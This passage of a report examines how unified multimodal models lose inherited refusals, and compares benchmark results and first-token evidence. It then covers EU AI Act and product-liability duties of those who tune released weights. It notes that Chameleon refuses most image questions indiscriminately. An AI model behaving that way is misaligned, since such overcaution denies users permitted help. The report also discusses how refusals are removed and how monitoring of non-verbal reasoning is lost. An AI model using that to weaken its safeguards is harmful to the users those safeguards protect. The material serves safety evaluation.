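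The larger risk is that a company will adopt the new architecture because it is cheaper to run, and give up its best means of supervising a much more capable model. Research groups publish new architectures in the hope that others will scale them up. A university can't control a company's decision to do so, and withholding the weights of a weak model would do little to prevent it, since the paper already explains the idea. But the team could show how much supervision would be lost by reporting, alongside speed and accuracy, how well a monitor catches planted faults in the new model and in a matched version that reasons in words.

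## Whether safety training survives conversion into a unified multimodal model

Teams often build a unified multimodal model by taking a language model that already refuses harmful requests and training it further on images and captions. This training can weaken the refusals even if the data contains nothing harmful. According to *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026), multimodal models typically inherit their refusals from the language model and get little safety training of their own, because unsafe multimodal examples are much harder to collect than text. Developers therefore usually don't restore any refusals that conversion removes.

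### Harmful text requests before and after conversion

Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, measured the damage to safety with Uni-SafeBench, a benchmark of 2,939 requests across seven tasks. They tested 16 models: two language models, three vision-language models (which take in images but produce only text), nine open unified models and two closed ones, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5.

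| Task | Requests | Where the harm lies |
|---|---|---|
| Writing text | 630 | In the written request |
| Generating an image | 390 | In the written request |
| Editing an image | 229 | In the change requested |
| Answering a question about an image | 455 | In both image and question |
| Answering a question about an image | 467 | In the image only |
| Answering a question about an image | 454 | In the question only |
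| Answering a question about an image | 314 | Only in the combination |

A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, judged every response twice. For contextual safety, it was given the response and a summary of the harmful intent, because advice to disconnect a red wire sounds harmless unless the reader knows the wire belongs to high-voltage equipment. For intrinsic safety, it was given only the response, which catches a gory picture even if the request was innocent. A response counted as safe only if it passed both judgments.

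Three experts labelled 2,939 responses by hand. The judge model's labels matched theirs for 94.4% of the contextual labels and 93.7% of the intrinsic ones. Agreement was lowest, at 79.9%, for the intrinsic safety of edited images, where the experts also disagreed with each other more. A much larger judge model rated 39.9% of Bagel's generated images unsafe in context, nearly double the original judge's 20.7%. For Bagel's text, the figure rose only from 46.3% to 49.0%, so the text results are much more reliable than the image results.

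The table below shows the share of the 630 harmful text requests that each open unified model handled safely, alongside the score of the language model it started from.

| Unified model | Who made it | Starting model | Safe before | Safe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show-o2 | National University of Singapore, with ByteDance | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 98.1% | 89.4% |
| Tar-7B | Chinese University of Hong Kong, with ByteDance | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 98.1% | 66.0% |
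| Bagel | ByteDance, with universities | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 98.1% | 51.4% |
| Tar-1.5B | As for Tar-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 96.5% | 87.6% |
| Harmon | Nanyang Technological University, with SenseTime | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 96.5% | 79.7% |
| Janus-Pro | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-LLM 7B Base | Not tested | 63.5% |
| JanusFlow | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-LLM 1.3B Base | Not tested | 16.2% |
| Emu3 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Llama-8B, version not given | Not tested | 17.3% |
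| Chameleon | Meta | None listed | Not applicable | 99.8% |

All five models that started from an instruction-tuned Qwen ended up less safe than their parent. Bagel failed on nearly half of requests, up from about one in fifty for its parent. Show-o2 lost much less safety, but still failed more than five times as often as Qwen. The larger Tar model lost more safety than the smaller one.

Show-o2 is an academic release and Bagel is a company release, judged by who leads the work and publishes the weights. Show-o2 kept more of its refusals, but two models are far too few to show that universities convert models more carefully than companies do.

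### Why Show-o2 might have lost less

The difference may come from how much the teams retrained their models. *Show-o2* (Xie, Yang and Shou, 2025) describes first training only the new image components, on about 66 million image-text pairs plus some video. The full model was then trained on 25 million selected examples, 9 million for interpreting images and 16 million for generating them. *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes training Bagel on trillions of tokens, so there was far more training during which the original refusals could fade.

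Nobody has tested this explanation, and one result complicates it. Xie and colleagues designed their two stages to preserve the language model's knowledge, yet Show-o2 scored 24 points below Qwen on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, while Bagel scored 7 points below. Show-o2 therefore kept more of Qwen's refusals than Bagel did, but less of its knowledge. Some of Show-o2's safe answers may have been too poor to do harm, but the judge counted explicit refusals in 51.9% of cases, so poor answers can't explain most of its safety score.

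There is also a small doubt about which version of Qwen2.5 Bagel was built from. Peng and colleagues list the instruction-tuned version, but Deng and colleagues call it only "Qwen2.5 LLM" when describing the architecture. If they used the base version, Bagel started with less refusal behavior that conversion could remove.

### Refusals that were never there

DeepSeek built Janus-Pro from a base model, so its safety score of 63.5% isn't evidence that it lost safety training. Peng and colleagues compare it with DeepSeek-VL-Chat, a vision-language model that scored 97.8%, and treat the gap as one sign that unification makes models less safe. But DeepSeek-VL-Chat had safety training. DeepSeek-VL-Base is a fairer comparison because it was built from the same base language model without that training. It scored 64.8%, nearly the same as Janus-Pro.

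Janus-Pro did worse than DeepSeek-VL-Base on some image questions. When only the question was harmful, it responded safely 46.0% of the time, compared with 61.0% for DeepSeek-VL-Base. Learning to generate images may have made it less safe in those cases, but Janus-Pro trails the chat model mostly because it never had that model's safety training.

Even the Qwen comparisons can't isolate the cause, because each team changed the architecture, the data and the training goals together. An older experiment on a related conversion controlled for more of these factors, and its results indicate that conversion can erode refusals even without harmful data. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, taught Llama-2 Chat 7B, a model with thorough safety training, to interpret images, after removing any text or picture that their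 filters flagged as unsafe. The share of harmful text requests it answered still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, while its general language ability hardly changed.

They also ran XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). Llama-2 Chat refused 68.0% of these before the conversion and 19.6% afterwards, so the conversion also greatly reduced unnecessary refusals. A report should include both pairs of numbers, since the first alone would make the conversion look purely harmful and the second alone would make it look like an improvement.

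### What happens to the first word

Peng and colleagues looked for a mechanism in the first token of each reply, using the same 630 text requests. A language model gives every possible token a probability p, and the entropy

H = −Σ p log p

measures how widely it spreads them. Entropy near zero means that the model is almost certain how to begin. The team also added up the probability of tokens that open a refusal.

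| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Tar-7B | Bagel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the first token | 0.097 | 0.537 | 2.880 |
| Probability of the likeliest first token | 97.1% | 85.7% | 28.7% |
| Total probability of refusal openings | 94.2% | 17.3% | 0.002% |
| Harmful text requests handled safely | 98.1% | 66.0% | 51.4% |

The order is the same in every row and fits the "shallow alignment" that *Beyond Token Positions* discusses, in which refusals depend heavily on a reply's opening words.

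Peng and colleagues suggest that unification flattens the distribution because the variety a model needs for generation conflicts with precise safety responses. That describes Bagel well but Tar rather poorly, since Tar's opening is still fairly predictable, though it is no longer a refusal. A simpler explanation is that further training taught both models other ways to start a reply. The team gives no first-token figures for Show-o2, which kept most of its safety and so would have been the most useful check.

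The first token also can't fully explain safety, since Bagel almost never opened with a refusal and still handled half the requests safely. The judge found explicit refusals in only 27.3% of Qwen's replies, although Qwen put 94% of its probability on refusal openings. The judge probably labelled many polite refusals as "safe" instead. Anyone using the benchmark should rely on the safe rate and be wary of the refusal rate.

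### Requests for images

None of the open unified models were recorded as refusing an image-generation request. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the judge's instructions for image responses included only the labels "safe" and "unsafe", with none for a refusal. It is still believable given how these models work.

*Modal Aphasia* (Aerni, Swanson and colleagues, 2025) explains why two of the tested models have no chance to refuse requests in image mode. Janus-Pro can produce text and image tokens in one sequence, but its standard image mode starts the reply with a marker that opens an image, so the model begins by generating an image. Harmon's image mode can only output an image. Any ability to refuse that these models inherited goes unused in these modes, because refusing requires text.

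Aerni and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, also showed that Janus-Pro can learn to decide whether to draw a requested picture. Using feet as a stand-in for harmful content, they trained the model on 110 requests to refuse and 110 harmless ones to fulfil. It then refused 89% of direct requests for feet and none of the harmless requests. When they switched back to the standard image mode, it drew feet as before. A team releasing a model like Janus-Pro therefore needs to provide both this training and example code that lets the model decide whether to draw, while a team with a model like Harmon needs a separate filter. The experiment covered one easily named subject, so teaching a model to refuse the full range of harmful pictures would take many more examples.

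When a model doesn't refuse a harmful request, its image can still count as safe because the model failed to draw what the user wanted. JanusFlow, the worst of all the models on harmful text, produced safe images 76.2% of the time, compared with 65.9% for Show-o2. JanusFlow also had the lowest score for following complicated image descriptions, and Show-o2 had the highest among the open models. Better image generation may well lower these safety scores unless someone adds safeguards.

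Some of the failures affect the users whom refusals are supposed to protect. Bagel safely handled only 20% of image requests about self-harm, compared with 90% of those involving the privacy of public figures. The self-harm figure is rough because it comes from 30 requests. Bagel was also less safe when editing images than when creating them, safely handling 45.0% of harmful edits and 63.6% of requests for new images.

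### Chameleon's near-perfect score

Meta's Chameleon had the highest overall safety score of the 16 models, 99.3%, but the lowest score on MMBench, a multiple-choice test about images, which Peng and colleagues used to measure usefulness. Chameleon scored 0.245 on MMBench, and Bagel scored 0.838.

The overall safety scores for Chameleon and Bagel aren't directly comparable. Chameleon's covers only five of the seven tasks because Meta withheld the model's image output. This excluded image generation and editing, where most unified models do badly. Bagel's score of 53.1% covers all seven.

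Peng and colleagues attribute Chameleon's low usefulness to indiscriminate refusal. MMBench alone can't establish this, because a model also loses points for misreading the picture. Better evidence comes from requests whose text and image are harmful only in combination, 93.0% of which Chameleon refused. Qwen2.5-VL refused fewer than 1% and still gave a safe answer 92.4% of the time, so a model could do well here without refusing. On text alone, Chameleon refused less than half the harmful requests and scored 0.508 on MMLU, about the same as Janus-Pro. Its excessive refusals therefore seem to be triggered by pictures in general.

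A student who wants help reading a chart would find such a model useless, and a developer would probably remove the refusals or pick another model. The tradeoff isn't inevitable. GPT-4o was safe 94.6% of the time on five tasks and scored 0.878 on MMBench, though OpenAI can also put filters around a hosted model.

The benchmark does not test whether models refuse harmless requests that merely sound harmful, which Peng and colleagues place outside its scope. Their usefulness tests consist of ordinary questions, so they would not detect a model that answers those but refuses to discuss medication or knives. The results also do not show how much of the safety that Bagel and Tar lost was excess caution, as some of Llama-2 Chat's was.

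### A second benchmark with disguised requests

*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, 13 of them open, with 6,802 requests. It starts from descriptions of harmful results and uses several requests for each, so the same harmful picture could come from a written prompt, an edit, a combination of two photographs or four rounds of editing. This makes the tasks easier to compare than in Uni-SafeBench, where each task has its own set of harms. The requests are also worded to look harmless, which makes the test much harder.

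Three models judged the answers. Across 20 combinations of model and task, their average risk ratings correlated closely with human ratings (r = 0.96). This is good evidence about which models and tasks are riskier, but weaker evidence about the exact failure rates. Bagel's failure rate on text requests was 42.9% according to one judge and 69.7% according to another.

The table shows failure rates on the two benchmarks for models that appear in both.

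| Model | Text, Uni-SafeBench | Text, UniSAFE | Images, Uni-SafeBench | Images, UniSAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 1.3% | 48.7% | Can't generate images | Can't generate images |
| Show-o2 | 10.6% | 54.1% | 34.1% | 65.8% |
| Janus-Pro | 36.5% | 50.3% | 33.8% | 64.1% |
| Bagel | 48.6% | 54.5% | 36.4% | 66.8% |

The large differences between models on text in Uni-SafeBench almost disappear in UniSAFE. Qwen2.5-VL itself failed on nearly half of the disguised requests, so the models related to it had little protection to lose. Show-o2's advantage over Bagel therefore seems to apply only to openly harmful requests. Such requests still matter most for ordinary users, since a teenager asking about starving herself is unlikely to disguise the question.

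The two benchmarks give much more consistent results for images. On each, the three unified models score within three percentage points of each other, as one would expect if none of them refuses. Lee and colleagues found no sign of a working safety filter in any open model. Even GPT-5, whose developer has strong text safeguards, failed on 26.4% of their image requests, compared with 6.2% of their text requests.

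BLIP3-o, one of the open models, is a useful special case because its developers froze Qwen2.5-VL and trained only an attached image generator. It failed on 47.7% of text requests, almost exactly the same rate as Qwen2.5-VL. Freezing the language model is a simple way to keep whatever refusals it has, but it did not help with image requests, where BLIP3-o failed 61.6% of the time.

Lee and colleagues also report that more capable models tend to be less safe, with a correlation of 0.96 between general ability and safety failures on text. They calculated it from four models, too few to establish a trend. The weakest of the four, the original Show-o, never gave a harmful answer when the request appeared as writing inside a picture, probably because it couldn't understand the writing.

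### Testing the parent and the converted model

A team that converts a safety-trained model can give the same requests to the original and the converted model. Any large difference between their responses is the effect of the conversion, so the team doesn't have to decide what refusal rate would be acceptable. The LLaDA team had no parent model for such a comparison.

The text comparison needs few requests. Suppose a team tries 200 openly harmful ones on each model and gets the rates that Qwen and Show-o2 had in Uni-SafeBench. The standard error of the difference is

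√(0.981 × 0.019 / 200 + 0.894 × 0.106 / 200) ≈ 0.024

so the measured loss would be 8.7 percentage points, give or take about 4.7. Even the mildest loss among the three 7-billion-parameter conversions would show up clearly, and losses like those of Tar-7B and Bagel would be impossible to miss.

The team should also run harmless requests on both models. It could use existing sets. *Reimagining Safety Alignment with An Image* (2025) uses 250 harmless prompts from XSTest and 1,000 harder ones from OR-1k. Under the same assumptions as for LLaDA's refusal test, running 200 harmful requests and the 250 XSTest prompts through both models would cost roughly $4 in chip time.

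Restoring lost refusals takes more care than measuring the loss. In the Llama-2 experiment, Lee and colleagues mixed multimodal safety examples into the conversion training. The model then resisted harmful requests that came with images but still answered 44.8% of the harmful text requests. Training on the same examples after the conversion cut that to 0.7%, but the model refused 73.2% of the harmless XSTest questions, more than the original Llama-2 Chat did. Lee and colleagues recommend merging the weights of a safety-trained version with those of a version that is good with images, which avoids most of the extra training.

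Another option is to strengthen the model's internal refusal pattern while it runs, which, like an output filter, leaves the weights unchanged. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* describes a way to do this using a pattern found from text alone, and reports large gains on harmful requests involving images and video.

A before-and-after test can't cover image generation, because the original language model couldn't generate images. The team has to test image generation as a new ability, and should assume that the language model's refusals don't apply to it until the results show otherwise.

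## Who is responsible after others have tuned the model

A model that refuses harmful requests on release may answer them after someone else tunes it, so the people who trained it can't guarantee how later versions will behave. Suppose a university group trains a chat model like LLaDA with a company's help and puts the weights on Hugging Face. A start-up tunes them into a study helper, which a school gives to its pupils. The university group, the company, Hugging Face, the start-up and the school could each do something to stop the study helper from giving a starving teenager tips on eating less, but each knows and can change different things.

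| | What it knows | What it can change | Main duties under EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| University team | The training data and stages, and any test results | Everything before release, then only its own page and later versions | If it is the provider: a copyright policy and a summary of training content |
| Industrial partner | Much the same as the university team | How much staff time, computing and safety expertise the project gets | The same, if it is the provider |
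| Hosting site | Download numbers, and which models people built from which | What a page must contain, who can download, whether the model stays up | None as provider of other people's models |
| Downstream developer (the start-up) | Its own training data and customers | The weights of its version, and any filters around them | Duties for its AI system, and liability if its product is defective |
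| Deployer (the school) | The pupils' ages and complaints | Supervision, and whether to keep using the product | Depend on the use and on national law |

After release, the university team knows the most about the model but has little influence over how people use it. A school that runs a study helper built on the model can quickly switch it off, but may not know that nobody trained the model to refuse harmful requests.

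### Who counts as the provider

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. In the European Commission's example, a developer that uploads a model to a repository someone else hosts is still the provider if the upload is part of a commercial activity. A host such as Hugging Face therefore doesn't take on the duties of the teams that upload models to it.

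The coordinator of a joint project is usually the provider, but Renmin and Ant Group shared the leadership of LLaDA equally. Renmin is more likely to be the provider because its group released the weights. Ant Group would be the more likely provider if it had commissioned the model and released it as its own.

The Act covers anyone who places a model on the EU market, including a team based in Beijing. A team that supplies its model elsewhere can avoid the provider's role by clearly excluding the EU. If a start-up then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU anyway, the start-up becomes the model's provider and would have to summarise training data it has probably never seen.

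A provider's own later versions count as the same model. So if Renmin is LLaDA's provider, its duties extend to LLaDA 1.5, which the group made by adding preference training. Different rules apply when an outsider tunes the model.

### The one-third rule

An outsider who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical test, the Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For LLaDA, that is

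1.11 × 10²³ / 3 ≈ 3.7 × 10²²

operations. Now suppose an outsider repeats the largest tuning job that LLaDA has had, Nie and colleagues' three passes over 4.5 million instruction pairs. If each pair has 1,000 tokens, this takes

6 × 8.02 × 10⁹ × 3 × 4.5 × 10⁶ × 1,000 ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁰

operations, 57 times too few. To become a provider, the outsider would need to train LLaDA on about 770 billion tokens, which would cost roughly $87,000 at the same rate as the original training.

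If the outsider doesn't know and can't estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²³ FLOP for models below the systemic-risk level. The table shows how the rule applies to four modifications. The figures for MOSA and Anole are rough conversions from chip time.

| Modification | Operations | One-third line | Over the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training LLaDA to refuse with MOSA | About 10¹⁸ | 3.7 × 10²² | No |
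| Restoring Chameleon's image output (Anole) | About 10¹⁹ | 3.3 × 10²² (substitute) | No |
| Repeating LLaDA's instruction tuning | 6.5 × 10²⁰ | 3.7 × 10²² | No |
| Converting Qwen2.5 7B into Dream | 2.6 × 10²² | 2.7 × 10²³ | No |

Ordinary safety tuning therefore doesn't make anyone a provider, and neither does tuning that removes refusals. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents this as a benefit, because most people can build on existing models without new paperwork.

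Compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model, though. Anole's developers restored Chameleon's ability to generate images with about four chip-hours of training. Dream's developers changed how Qwen generates text with about 3% of the compute used to train Qwen originally. The one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that either change was significant, but neither team would have had much reason to expect that.

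An earlier draft, described in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), would have treated Dream differently. It set a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10²¹ operations, and Dream's conversion used almost nine times that many. The Commission switched to a relative threshold, explaining that larger models take more compute to modify in the same way. As a result, a team that converts a heavily trained model can have fewer duties than one that trains a weaker model from scratch. LLaDA's developers may be providers while Dream's are not, although the two chat models are about equally capable and easy to misuse.

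Even a developer whose modification is large enough to cross the threshold has duties only for the changes, and for a model of this size those duties don't include a refusal test. The EU's new bans on systems that make intimate images of people without their consent are an important exception, because they can apply directly to a downstream developer, however small the modification.

The guidance is still developing. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a 2026 FAQ also considers who has operational control over the modified system. That would be a more sensible test for the study helper, because the start-up decides what pupils can ask and what happens to the answers.

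### Who pays when someone is hurt

The Commission's guidelines don't deal with liability, which follows different rules. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. People injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless, and injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product. It is less clear whether weights released on their own do, because the directive excludes mere information and source code.

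The directive usually won't apply to a university team's release, because it doesn't cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to the recitals, which explain how to read the law, putting such software on an open repository doesn't in itself count as supplying it on the market. A team could lose this protection by using an access gate to collect personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

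A company that builds free software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software, while the non-commercial developer is not. So the start-up would have to answer for LLaDA's missing refusals even if it had tuned the model only on algebra.

The company couldn't rely on a warning in LLaDA's model card either, because a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A contract disclaimer can't limit what the company owes an injured person. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, given its foreseeable use and intended users. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as the predictable behaviour of children. A study helper for teenagers that gives advice on starving would probably fail this standard.

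The pupil would still have to prove the defect and its link to her injury. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, she can ask the court to presume them once she has shown they are likely. The start-up could then try to rebut the presumption, and a record of refusal tests would be useful evidence.

Product law also has its own test for modifiers, which doesn't involve compute. Someone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer. Unless product-safety rules set another threshold, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

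- It changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk.

Removing refusals from a commercial chatbot could meet both conditions, no matter how little training it took, but the change would be far too small to make anyone a provider under the AI Act.

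A company like Ant Group is more exposed to liability than a university. If its involvement made a future release commercial, the company could be liable for a defective component alongside the start-up, and the pupil could claim the full amount from either. The company would have a defence if the defect came from the start-up's design or instructions. A small university spin-off could protect itself better by having customers agree in the contract not to recover their costs from it.

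These rules leave a gap when nobody in the chain acts commercially. A teenager might download a free model that a hobbyist has tuned, run it at home and come to harm. She could still sue under national law, but would generally have to prove that someone was at fault. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it last year. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the European Parliament split in October over whether to bring such rules back. Socialists and Greens were in favour, and one Green member compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes at home. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, argued that the AI Act was already a full rulebook.

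In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a Socialist member of the Parliament, discuss the problem of dividing responsibility along the chain. A new law could easily make this problem worse for universities. Some supporters want it to cover testing and development, which could give researchers a reason to publish nothing unless the law distinguishes a company's test from a student's experiment.

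### What a licence can do

A team can use a licence to set conditions for anyone who uses or modifies its model. Under the Commission's guidelines, an open licence can ban specific dangerous uses and require modified versions to carry the same or comparable terms. LLaDA's MIT licence does neither, so the start-up could publish its version on almost any terms. The LLaDA team could choose a stricter licence for its next model, but it can't withdraw the permission it has already given for this one.

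Bans on misuse mostly influence people who were going to behave fairly well anyway, such as those at a company with a legal department, rather than scammers, who won't read the terms. To enforce a ban, the university would have to notice the breach, find out who was behind it and go to court, possibly abroad. Few research groups have the money for that, and winning wouldn't remove other copies of the model.

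Licence terms seem to be passed on when people republish a model, though. *LLaDA-8B dLLM*, a version of LLaDA for Apple computers, states that it is subject to the earlier developers' licences and asks users to review them. MSALab's *LLaDA 8B Instruct HF*, a copy in a different file format, refers users to the original model card for the authoritative terms. Both uploaders made some effort to pass on the legal conditions, even though LLaDA's licence requires very little.

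A team could use this habit by requiring everyone who republishes the model to keep a one-line safety warning with it. The warning would reach well-meaning developers, who are most likely to act on it. The Commission allows open licences to require credit to the original authors, and a short warning seems a similarly small burden, but the guidelines don't mention it as an acceptable condition.

### Hosts, funders and universities

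Hugging Face can enforce a condition without going to court because it controls the download page, but it currently requires little. In June 2026, GSAI-ML's *iLLaDA-8B-Base* had an empty model card. The model had ten downloads in the previous month, far below the 10,000 at which Hugging Face says it requires documentation. GSAI-ML's *LLaDA-8B-Base* had 85,924 downloads in a month as of May. A rule that begins at 10,000 downloads leaves the first few thousand people without documentation. A compulsory field at upload would avoid this.

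The site also keeps a "model tree", which links each model to the versions people have made from it. If a team declared that its model had no refusal training, Hugging Face could show that statement on every derivative's page until the new developers reported their own test results. The warning would reach the start-up even if it had never looked at the original card. Some uploaders might leave out the parent model's name to avoid the label, but doing so would make their work harder to find.

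Funders can set conditions earlier than anyone else. A grant could include $800 for a refusal test and require the team to publish the result with any chat model. Any of LLaDA's funders could have done this before training began. Conferences can refuse to publish the final paper until the model card is complete.

Universities are best placed to deal with what happens after others have tuned a model, because they remain after the first author leaves. GSAI-ML's *LLaDA MoE v2 30B A3B Base*, released in August 2026, gives one author's university address for questions. That is better than no contact on the card, but it depends on one person. A department could provide a shared address and name somebody who can change a card or take down a faulty model. A review committee for every set of weights would be excessive, since most research models are too weak or too obscure to justify the delay.

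### Whether others add the missing safeguards

Research teams sometimes assume that whoever builds a product will add the safety training. This division of work would be reasonable if product builders regularly did so. In July 2026, the Hugging Face page for *LLaDA-8B dLLM* showed 36 fine-tuned versions of what appears to be LLaDA's chat model. The site counts compressed copies and small add-ons separately, so the total number of derivatives is higher.

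Six models that other people built from LLaDA's base or chat version give some idea of what they wanted:

- MMaDA's developers turned it into a unified multimodal model.
- mousezhang, in *math llada8b*, provides an add-on for mathematical reasoning. The card gives no test scores and describes the add-on as inheriting the base model's limitations.
- *DiBO-TFBind8* is a version of the base model that its developers trained in three stages for a single optimisation task.
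- *LLaDA-8B dLLM* answers in fewer steps and takes up less memory.
- MSALab changed the file format.
- mlx-community's *LLaDA-8B-Instruct-mlx-8bit* is a compressed copy.

None of these six derivatives was made to add refusals. They aren't a random sample, and even in a random sample, finding none in six would be compatible with up to about 39% of all derivatives being safety-tuned. LLaDA 1.5 did receive a little safety training, but from the original group, not from outsiders.

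Anole and the unified models converted from Qwen2.5 were also built to add a new ability to an existing model, and none is safer than its parent.

The claim is more accurate for research than for finished models. Safety researchers took up LLaDA within months, and methods such as MOSA and A2D greatly reduced its harmful answers. A start-up still has to know about these methods and apply them. Companies may add refusals or filters to products without publishing the weights, so a public count can miss some of the best safety work.

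LLaDA's original model card didn't point to a safer version, understandably, since the safety work came later. The team could now link to a tested version or to the code for one. The model tree alone isn't much help, because it groups derivatives by how people made them rather than by how safely they behave.

Saying that a tuned model "inherits the limitations" of its base model can also understate its risks. A maths add-on might weaken LLaDA's refusals, as other tuning for harmless purposes has done, and neither its developer nor its users would know without a test.

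### Foreseeability, control and capacity

A university team may have no legal duty to prevent these harms, but it can still have a moral one. The argument for that duty rests first on what the team could have expected. LLaDA's developers trained a chat model to follow instructions and let companies use it, so they could foresee that somebody would build a chatbot. Others have since made tuning easier. For example, NVIDIA's *LLaDA* page offers ready-made recipes for diffusion language models.

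Whether a team could foresee a harm matters most when the harm comes from ordinary use. A pupil who asks a study helper about dieting, for example, is using it much as its makers intended. Teams can foresee that people will misuse almost anything, but that alone does not make them responsible for every misuse. Someone who deliberately tunes a model for fraud has made a separate choice and deserves most of the blame, though the original team keeps some responsibility if it made a serious harm much more likely.

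Some people would hold the start-up or the school responsible because both have control when the harm occurs. They can add a filter, supervise the pupils or stop using the product, while the university can't see the conversations. This is a good argument for expecting more from a company that sells to children than from a research group.

But the school can use its control only if it knows what is wrong. If a team clearly reports that its model answers 20% of harmful requests, the start-up has a fair chance to fix the problem, and is mostly to blame for what follows if it goes ahead without doing so. A team that publishes no test result keeps more of the responsibility, because it was in the best position to find out.

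Doing some of the safety work early is also cheaper. Running an $800 refusal test on each of the 36 fine-tuned versions would cost $28,800, and every developer would still have to add any missing refusals. The original team can add them once. Those refusals would probably survive a format conversion and mostly survive compression, but further training could erode them, so developers who retrain the model would have to test it again.

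Capacity matters because it is unfair to demand what someone can't do, but a company can sometimes supply what a small team lacks. For example, Ant Group has published collections of guard models, which screen requests and answers, under the same Hugging Face account as LLaDA2.0, the company-led model family that Bie and colleagues introduced. Ant Group could presumably share that expertise with an academic partner.

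It is fairer to judge a joint project by what its most capable partner could have done, not just whoever uploads the weights. Otherwise, companies could avoid responsibility by letting students publish for them. A student working alone can still release just the base model and leave whoever turns it into a chatbot to decide what it should refuse.

When many people each contribute a little to a harm, everyone can plausibly point to someone else. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Treating responsibility as a fixed amount to divide makes it worse, since each new person in the chain seems to reduce everyone else's share. EU product law avoids that mistake for commercial suppliers by letting an injured person claim the whole loss from any one of those liable. Morally, too, the start-up's failure to test its study helper doesn't excuse a well-funded team that knew its chat model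 lacked refusal training and didn't tell anyone.
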